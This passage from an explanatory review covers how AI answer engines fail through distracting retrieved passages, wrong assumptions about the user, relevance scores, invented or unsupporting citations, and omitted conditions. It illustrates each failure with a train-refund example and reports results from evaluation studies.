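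A distracting passage can lower accuracy even when the prompt also contains the right passage. When Amiraz and colleagues added a strongly distracting passage, one that scored above 0.8, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven open models. The accuracy of the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, but a weakly distracting passage lowered it by only one point.

One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage described the song's appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but a small model gave that film as its answer. When the researchers had a model write several types of distracting passages, those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most effective on average, and those that only covered a related topic were the least. Sharing a subject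 with the question therefore seems to matter less than containing something that could pass for an answer. Northline's cancellation page also contains possible answers, an amount and a time limit.

Extra passages also make the prompt longer, and length alone might make a model less accurate. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of the passages fixed and changed only how closely they matched the question. Phi-2, a small open model, gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time when it had only the correct passage. This fell to 24.5% when 19 closely matching passages were added, and rose to 30.5% when 15 of those 19 were replaced with passages that matched less closely.

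Resemblance therefore caused some of the loss. It is unclear how much of the rest came from length, because four similar excerpts remained in the prompt. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, included the right answer in its reply 9 points more often after the replacement. However, its gain in exact answers was not statistically clear and disappeared when the excerpts were 80 words instead of 50. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial tools.

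Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Lost in the Noise* and found some much steeper drops. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions for testing retrieval systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a text written to resemble the question's subject matter. On SealQA, another question set, its score fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 with the look-alike text. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than five points on MultihopRAG, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse there with random documents than with look-alikes. A language model wrote the look-alike texts specifically for these questions, so the score of 33.0 shows how badly such a distractor can mislead a model, but not how often an ordinary search would return a text that misleading.

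In the same experiments, giving the models tools and several steps improved their results on clean prompts, but when distractors were present, these agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent treats a misleading document as evidence, forms a partial conclusion from it and carries that conclusion into later steps. An agent that mistook Northline's cancellation page for its delay policy might spend its remaining searches on cancellation deadlines.

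Completely unrelated documents do less harm than look-alikes in most of these results, and some researchers thought they might even help. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) revisits an experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues in which adding random documents sometimes improved accuracy. The benefit disappeared for several modern models, and the paper attributes the original improvement largely to the experiment's settings. Adding random text to a prompt is therefore not a reliable defence against look-alikes.

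### Assumptions about who is asking

People rarely mention their country, age or health when they ask a question. A system that doesn't ask for these details has to assume them, and a wrong assumption produces an answer that addresses the question but doesn't apply to the person who asked it.

Ceron and colleagues built WILDSEEK partly to look for irrelevant answers. It contains 3,077 queries from people's conversations with chatbots, collected between 2023 and 2025. The researchers sorted them into 1,162 factoid queries, which a single verifiable source could answer, and 1,915 analytical ones, which call for comparison, instructions, prediction or advice. "Foods high in protein" is factoid, while "How do I establish boundaries?" is analytical. They selected queries on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law, so the set doesn't represent everything people ask.

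They ran the queries on three models, each with and without web search. An automated fact-checker split the answers to factoid queries into claims, searched for evidence on each and gave a factuality score from 0 to 1. Another model used a written rule to check for US-centred framing. An answer failed if the query gave no sign of a country and the answer treated American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as universal without a caveat.

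| Model | Factuality, without → with search | US-centred framing, factoid queries, without → with search | US-centred framing, analytical queries, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 → 0.896 | 4.9% → 8.0% | 3.0% → 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 → 0.916 | 14.2% → 9.1% | 13.4% → 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 → 0.852 | 10.6% → 21.0% | 9.5% → 20.6% |

Only Gemini's rise in factuality was statistically significant. US-centred framing appeared in about 9% of answers without search and 13% with it. The rate fell with search for Gemini but roughly doubled for Claude. One possible reason for the increases is that American pages dominate many English-language results, though the study didn't test this. The study tested only whether search lowered the rate, so its results don't show whether the increases were significant.

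Irrelevant answers are easy to miss. Someone asked, "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer listed the US tax authority, the Department of Veterans Affairs and county assessors' offices. This is a good answer for an American reader, but it covers the wrong country for a reader in Manila and never mentions which country it describes.

The 9% figure is rough. Two people who labelled a sample agreed only weakly on this criterion, with a kappa of 0.28 that rose to 0.40 after discussion (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model that applied the rule matched the human labels on 83% of just 31 examples. The rate also covers all the answers, including those on subjects like nutrition where the country often makes no difference, so it must be higher among questions where the country matters. But a default to the United States will often be correct for people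 writing in English. The test also gave the models only the query, whereas a product like ChatGPT may estimate the user's location.

US-centred framing was about as common for factoid queries as for analytical ones, but most of the other faults in WILDSEEK were more common in answers to analytical queries. Without search, answers gave personal advice without a needed disclaimer or referral for 7.3% of factoid queries and 21.3% of analytical ones. Ceron and colleagues call this "overreliance", although it describes the content of the answer, not how far users trust it. Answers that could harm vulnerable people, for instance by giving specific calorie targets to someone who might have an eating disorder, made up 8.0% and 10.6% respectively. These answers also fit the user poorly, because they are written as if for a healthy adult.

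The researchers also examined the websites the models retrieved. For factoid queries, GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different sites, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. Among informational sites with a credibility rating, 77% of GPT-5.4's were rated highly credible, compared with 63% of Gemini's and 67% of Claude's. A credible source can still be irrelevant to a particular reader, as a US government page would be to someone asking about Philippine tax.

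Telling a model who is asking changes its answers, though not always usefully. Sadi and colleagues put 50 medical questions to their five models with different introductions. Answers averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 when the user identified as a patient and 268 when the user identified as a physician. Patients and physicians presumably need different explanations, but the answers they received did not differ significantly in length. Length is a crude measure, and the content may have differed more.

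### Scoring relevance automatically

Developers can't read every answer, so many use software to score relevance. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a widely copied method that works backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. Another model converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software measures how closely each generated question matches the user's original. The score is the average:

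answer relevance = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Each s is the cosine similarity between one generated question and the original. It can range from −1 to 1, and a higher number means a closer match. Ragas generates three questions by default, according to its *Answer Relevancy* documentation page.

Suppose the software scores the sound reply to the traveller, "A full refund, unless you have a season ticket. Claim on Northline's online form within 28 days." The model might generate "What refund does Northline give for a late train?", "What can I get back after a delay?" and "How do I claim on Northline's form?" If their similarities to the original question are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is

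(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7

The instructions for claiming lowered the score, although the traveller needs them. The method penalises anything that seems to stray from the wording of the question, whether or not it is useful.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If "A full refund" were changed to "Half your fare", the generated questions would be much the same, so the false reply would also score about 0.7. In Ragas' own example, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.92. If the year were wrong, the obvious question to generate would still be "When was the first Super Bowl?" Es and colleagues intended this, and they measure support from the retrieved text separately. A high relevance score can still be mistaken for a sign of overall quality.

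The method also mostly can't detect whether an answer fits the user's situation, because it compares only the question and the answer. The answer "Passengers get half their fare back after an hour's delay" would lead it to generate questions close to the traveller's, whichever country's law the answer describes.

Es and colleagues tested the measure on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, with two answers to each. It agreed with human judges on the better answer 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10. But the researchers produced the worse answers by telling ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". The test therefore shows that the measure can detect some incomplete answers, but is weaker evidence that it can detect replies that miss the question altogether. Even when an answer is incomplete, the measure probably detects the omission only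 if the question mentioned what was left out. In Ragas' example, "France is in western Europe" is a poor answer to a question that also asks for the capital. The traveller never mentioned season tickets, so leaving out the exclusion would lower an answer's score little, if at all.

Later versions penalize abstention heavily. According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which describes a reimplementation of the Ragas method, an answer scores 0 if the model flags it as noncommittal every time it generates a question. "I couldn't find Northline's rules on delays" would then score lower than the reply about cancelling a ticket, whereas Brabant's graders would have ranked it higher.

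## Missing and misleading attribution: claims whose origin cannot be checked

An answer can be true and relevant but still leave the reader unable to tell where it came from. A citation should let the reader check a claim, judge its source and credit its author. The table shows five ways attribution can fail, again using Northline as the example.

| Failure | Answer | Link given | Consequence for the traveller |
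|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | "You get a full refund once a train is 60 minutes late." | None | Has to search again to check it |
| Dead or invented link | The same | A Northline address that returns an error | Has to search again, though the answer looked sourced |
| Real page that does not support the claim | The same | Northline's page on cancellations | Has to read the page to discover the problem |
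| Copy cited instead of the original | The same | A travel blog that pasted in Northline's terms last year | Can check the wording, but not whether the rule still applies |
| Weak source cited correctly | "Refunds start at 120 minutes." | The old forum post | Can see that the evidence is poor, but only by opening the link |

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of work on patient information, reports that models often gave no references unless someone asked for them. Readers can at least see when an answer has no references. The review adds that invented references can mislead patients who try to check what they have read.

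The copied terms are accurate, so they would pass a test that only checks whether the cited page supports the claim. But the blog gets the credit and the visit, and its copy of the terms may not be updated when Northline changes its rules.

In the forum post example, attribution is present, because the link leads to the page that contains the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. It argues that an ordinary citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that reliably.

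A source can also be inadequate in ways a reader won't discover by opening it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. They count this as an omission if the source has a relevant relationship with the product, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship affects how a reader should interpret that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. They tested their software only on synthetic records, so their results don't show how common such omissions are.

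### Links that lead nowhere

Dead and invented links are the easiest of these failures to detect, since software can test a link without understanding the text. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents had produced. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed, and they counted failed links without one as invented.

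Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound, but it could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. The systems date from 2025 or earlier.

The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that search once, but this difference reflects one product more than agents in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

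None of the failed links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy to show that the page had once existed. A system that copied addresses from a slightly outdated search index would sometimes cite pages that had since disappeared, so these models were probably making up some addresses themselves. The samples were small, at 296 to 402 links per model.

This fault is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of a sample of these were live. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that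 the tool had flagged.

### When a source supports a claim

A link that opens may still lead to the wrong evidence, so researchers need a definition of support. The usual one comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement *attributable to identified sources* if it meets two conditions:

- The system provides, along with the statement *s*, some identified part *P* of a collection of documents, such as a paragraph from a web page.
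- A typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*."

In their example, the source says that the Beatles' guitarist George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968. The statement to be checked is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. It passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the source never gives it.

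The test applies to what a sentence means in context. "He was 25 years old" could be about anyone, so a judge first has to fill in who "he" was and when. A judge who skips this step can pass a claim that the source doesn't support. Suppose an answer about delays includes "You have 28 days" and links to Northline's cancellation page, which sets a 28-day limit for cancellations. The page matches the sentence read alone, but doesn't support the full claim that passengers have 28 days to seek a refund for a delay. The judge also needs to know when a statement was made, since "Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

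Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth and source quality from the definition, so the forum post's false claim about 120 minutes counts as attributable.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this definition into two scores for a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of the answer's checkable statements that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

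Suppose Northline has two further pages, one that gives only the deadline for claims and one that contains only the online form. An answer engine produces these five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| You get a full refund once a train is 60 minutes late. | Source A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You must claim within 28 days on the online form. | Deadline page, form page | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
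| Season tickets don't qualify. | Source A, Source B | Yes, by Source A | 1 of 2 |
| Northline pays refunds within 14 days. | Source A | No | 0 of 1 |
| You also get a £20 voucher. | None | No | None |

citation recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

citation precision = 4 / 6 ≈ 67%

The second row shows how Liu and colleagues treat partial support. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support it fully and no single citation does. Without this rule, a system would score lower for combining information from two pages.

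Evaluating an answer requires both scores because either one alone is easy to inflate. Citing every page on the web for every statement would give high recall and very low precision. An answer with twenty statements and one accurate link would have 100% precision and 5% recall. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is about 63% in the example (2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67)).

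Neither score measures whether a claim is true. The true 14-day claim and the false voucher claim lower recall by the same amount. Replacing the first statement with "Refunds start at 120 minutes", linked to the forum post, would leave both scores unchanged.

The scores also depend on which statements are counted as needing support. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They also treat each sentence as one statement, so a sentence with three supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as unsupported. Both choices make recall stricter than many readers would need.

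### The first audit

Liu and colleagues were the first to audit commercial tools with these measures. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Trained annotators compared the answers with the cited pages and rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

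| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% became the study's best-known result, and people often shorten it to "half of sentences are unsupported". YouChat, which rarely cited anything, accounts for much of the unsupported sentences. The other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia but 44.3% for the essay questions, probably because no web page answers those directly.

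The engines with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, though with only four engines this is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text was irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution.

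### Letting software check the citations

Annotators in that audit needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, which is too slow for tests with tens of thousands of links. Most later studies use automatic support checkers. A typical checker works in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into statements and decides which of them need a citation.
2. It matches each statement with its citations.
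3. It downloads the cited pages.
4. It gives a model the statement and the text of the page, and asks whether the page supports the statement.
5. It combines the verdicts into a score.

The model in step 4 may be a small classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, or a general language model given written instructions. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that two small dedicated checkers, MiniCheck and HHEM, match large models at this task at a fraction of the cost.

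*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model judges whether cited passages support the sentences that cite them, using answers from 45 systems entered in a public competition. GPT-4o received one sentence and one cited passage at a time and rated the support as full, partial or none. Its instructions suggested checking whether the sentence would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it, which is essentially Rashkin and colleagues' test.

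GPT-4o and a human judge gave the same grade in 56% of 6,742 cases. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the human judges. On a separate set of topics, where the human judges could see GPT-4o's grade before choosing theirs, agreement was 72%. Seeing the grade may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it.

The human grades weren't a reliable standard either. Another person who re-examined 537 of the pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judge (0.07). In one example, an answer made one claim about Taylor Swift's relationship with Jake Gyllenhaal and one about Joe Jonas, but the published excerpt of the passage it cited discusses only Gyllenhaal. The human judge graded this as full support and GPT-4o graded it as partial support, which seems more accurate.

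However, both sets of grades ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. An automatic checker can therefore be good enough to compare systems but still be unreliable for judging whether a particular link supports a particular sentence.

Mistakes also arise when checkers match citations to statements, before judging support, and when they score the result. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence, while other checkers apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A three-sentence paragraph with one link at the end could therefore have two uncited statements by one method and none by the other. Methods also score partial support differently. Thakur and colleagues give it half a point, but the precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, accepts a citation if the source supports "some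 key points" of the statement. That test could pass "A full refund and a £20 voucher" with a link to Source A. Two studies can therefore report very different "citation precision" for the same answers.

### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for medical answers. It splits each answer into individual medical statements, downloads the cited pages and checks the statements against them. Wu and colleagues used it on seven models, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors assess the results independently.

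Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual share was about half, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain responses.

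An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that GPT-4 with search did not invent links, but almost half its responses contained a claim that the linked pages did not support. A patient could not have found these claims just by checking that the links opened.

### Research agents

The same pattern appears in the long reports that research agents write. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. A language model made the last two judgements, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts. The table shows five of the models.

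| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in these reports almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but for several of the models, the page supports the claim only about half the time. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025), another audit of search and research tools, found citation accuracy of 40–80%.

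These figures don't show that citations have become worse since Liu and colleagues' 74.5% in 2023. The reports are longer, and Onweller and colleagues count a citation as failed whenever the judge is uncertain. Their software also applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the link was not meant to support. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

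The comparison within the study is more informative. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many times two models could use their search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and fit the topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. A model with more material may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

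Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the point at which such errors enter. They studied three open-source systems in which several agents, each running a language model, pass information along. One agent summarizes search results, another writes notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

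- *Hallucination*: the agent's input doesn't support the statement. This is a faithfulness definition, so a true statement could count.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the statement, but the part that does so had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

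Agents that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes, but in Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of the sampled sentences. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the system had the evidence but the link to it was missing or incomplete.

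Hirsch and colleagues tried a fairly simple fix. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and the reports did not get worse. Their checker matched the final human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, so the shares they report are approximate.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

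Even a page that fully supports a claim may not be where the claim came from. A model might answer from memory that Northline's refunds start at 60 minutes, then find a retrieved page that agrees and link to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. The paper defines a citation as *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the system retrieved the document and it causally influenced the statement.

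Some systems can't produce faithful citations by design, because they write the whole answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards. A model that writes the answer and its citations together might produce faithful ones, but the finished text looks the same either way. Wallat and colleagues therefore devised a test that changes the documents:

1. The model, Command R+, answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
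2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model cited, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and add it to the end of another document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers record whether it now cites the altered document.

A phrase like "Emperor penguin" added to the end of an unrelated page is not evidence, so a model that cites the page is presumably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The study's summary gives the share of citations that lack faithfulness as "up to 57%". That figure comes from one condition of a test designed to fool the model, so it does not measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

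Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. The control matters most for documents the model had already cited for another reason. If any citation of such a document counts as a success, the planted phrase appears to work 79–90% of the time, but the model cited the same documents 100% of the time without it. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is therefore hard to interpret without a similar control.

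The test with relevant but uncited passages is more reliable, because the model had not originally cited those passages for the claim. After the phrase was planted in one of them, the model cited that passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. For example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

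Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but the agents were given fixed passages instead of searching as they had been trained to. The result is unsurprising, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on which passage the model cites.

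Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and then attached the wrong link. The results are good evidence that a model can cite a passage because its words match the claim, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

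Faithfulness matters to readers even when the linked page supports the answer. If the link leads to Source A and Source A contains the 60-minute rule, the traveller can check the claim and get the refund, however the model produced the answer. But Wallat and colleagues note that checking is difficult in fields like law and medicine, where readers may have to rely on the model having used the document properly. Faithfulness also affects later answers. If Northline raises the threshold to 90 minutes, a system that relies on the page will change its answer, while one that relies on memory may keep giving 60 and link to a page that now contradicts it. A link added afterwards also credits an author who contributed nothing, and Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that other sources can be paraphrased without a link.

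The Northline case suggests a more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues describe but did not run. A researcher could change the threshold in the retrieved copy of Source A from 60 to 90 minutes and ask again. If the model had relied on the page, it should now answer "90 minutes" or base its answer on something else. If it still answered "60 minutes" and cited Source A, the citation would be wrong, and the earlier correct citation would look like a coincidence.

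## Incomplete answers: true statements that leave out what matters

An answer can be true, relevant and correctly cited but still leave the reader with a false belief. For example, a season-ticket holder who reads the reply "A full refund" will expect money that Northline won't pay.

The reader forms the false belief by inferring something from what is missing. The philosopher Paul Grice described such inferences in his essay *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes following a maxim of quantity, to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative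 teacher would have mentioned anything good about the student's philosophy.

The traveller reasons in much the same way:

1. I asked what I could get back.
2. Anyone who knew of a condition that could cost me the refund would have mentioned it.
3. The reply mentions no conditions.
4. So there are none I need to worry about.

This is sensible reasoning with a false conclusion. The conclusion appears nowhere in the answer, which is why sentence-by-sentence checking misses it.

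Grice was writing about people, who have intentions, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. Intentions matter to whether the system deceived the traveller, but much less to whether the traveller is misled. The reader only has to expect a complete answer to make the inference, and answer engines encourage that expectation by presenting a finished reply based on pages the reader hasn't seen. A list of links encourages it less, because few people would mistake a page title for the whole answer.

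A system can keep readers from assuming an answer is complete without supplying the missing fact. A traveller who reads "A full refund, but check the exclusions on Northline's page" at least learns that exclusions exist. A standing notice that answers may be incomplete helps much less, because it appears under every answer and doesn't show which ones leave something out.

### What an answer can safely leave out

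Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said about its subject. The second half of Grice's maxim, to give no more information than is needed, is a reason not to include it all. An omission matters if the missing fact would lead someone who might plausibly ask the question to act differently or reach a different conclusion.

| What is missing | Question and answer | What the reader doesn't learn | Effect |
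|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed | "What can I get back?" "A full refund, unless you have a season ticket. Claim on Northline's online form within 28 days." | The form asks for a ticket number | None, since the form itself will ask for it |
| A condition | "What can I get back?" "A full refund." | The deadline and the season-ticket exclusion | The reader may miss the deadline or make a hopeless claim |
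| Uncertainty | "How late must a train be?" "60 minutes." | The system found two undated copies of the rules with different thresholds | The reader trusts the answer more than the evidence allows |
| A viewpoint | "Is Northline's refund policy fair?" "Northline refunds the whole fare after an hour and lets you claim online." | Passengers' groups object that season-ticket holders get nothing | The reader concludes that nobody has a serious complaint |

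A fact can belong in more than one row. If an answer leaves out the season-ticket exclusion, someone claiming a refund is missing a condition, while someone judging the policy is missing part of a viewpoint.

### Scoring an answer by its missing points

To measure omissions, a tester first needs a list of what should have been there. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used such lists since 2003. A *nugget* is one point that a good answer to a given question should contain. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, adapted the method to answers written by language models:

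1. A person or a model reads documents relevant to the question and lists the points they contain, each in a few words.
2. Each point gets a label. A *vital* point must appear in a good answer, while an *okay* point is worth having but not essential.
3. A person or a model reads the answer and marks each point as present (1), partly present (0.5) or absent (0). The wording doesn't have to match.
4. The score is the average mark, either for the vital points alone or for all of them.

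For the traveller's question, the full refund, the 28-day limit and the season-ticket exclusion are rated vital, and the online form is rated okay. Suppose the answer is "A full refund. Claim soon on Northline's online form." This answer includes the refund and the form, but it gives the 28-day limit only as "soon" and omits the season-ticket exclusion.

| Point | Label | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | Vital | 1 |
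| 28-day limit | Vital | 0.5, because "soon" only hints at a deadline |
| Season-ticket exclusion | Vital | 0 |
| Online form | Okay | 1 |

vital score = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 50%

overall score = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 62.5%

The overall score is higher because the form, the least important point, counts as much as the refund. Pradeep and colleagues also define a weighted score in which okay points count half, which gives (1.5 + 0.5) / (3 + 0.5), or about 57%. Their main measure counts only vital points that are fully present, so this answer scores 1/3, or 33%. This stricter measure seems right for a deadline, because a traveller who takes "soon" to mean "this month or next" is not helped by a partly correct answer.

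Nugget scores measure only which of the listed facts an answer contains. If the sound reply to the traveller also promised a £20 voucher, it would still score 100%.

### How much TREC systems leave out

In 2025, TREC replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences. One asked how sports affect society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Systems had up to 400 words to answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 22 requests on which people had edited the nuggets, or points an answer should cover, and marked the answers. The best of 20 entries fully covered 39% of the vital points, and the median was about 25%.

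The organisers also divided each request into sub-topics and counted a sub-topic as covered if the answer fully included at least one of its points. The best entry covered 70% of the sub-topics, but its answers left out most of the points the assessors considered essential.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026), by one of the teams that entered, gives scores for the 2026 competition. Reports could now be up to 1,024 words long, and a language model marked which points were present. The table shows the share of vital points fully covered.

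| Requests | Who wrote the list of points | Best entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch (17) | People | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| Second batch (25) | People | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| Second batch (same 25) | Software | 66.6% | 15.5% |

The scores are much higher than in 2025, but the two years aren't comparable. The requests and documents changed, answers were allowed to be more than twice as long, and software did the marking. In 2025, software gave higher marks than people did. The entry that scored 39% with human markers scored 48% when software marked it against the human-edited lists.

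These figures also don't show how often answers mislead. The competition entries were mostly research systems, and many of the vital points were matters of judgement. One vital point for the sports request was that events like the Olympics foster national pride. Missing this is unlikely to harm a reader, but a traveller who isn't told about the 28-day limit could lose the whole fare.

A system can lose information at any stage from the search to the final edit. In one of Zendel and colleagues' systems, a model wrote a 922-word report on rules for using AI in hiring. A review step then prompted it to add a citation to the first sentence and keep the rest. The model returned only the corrected 21-word sentence. The software accepted this as the whole report, and it scored zero.

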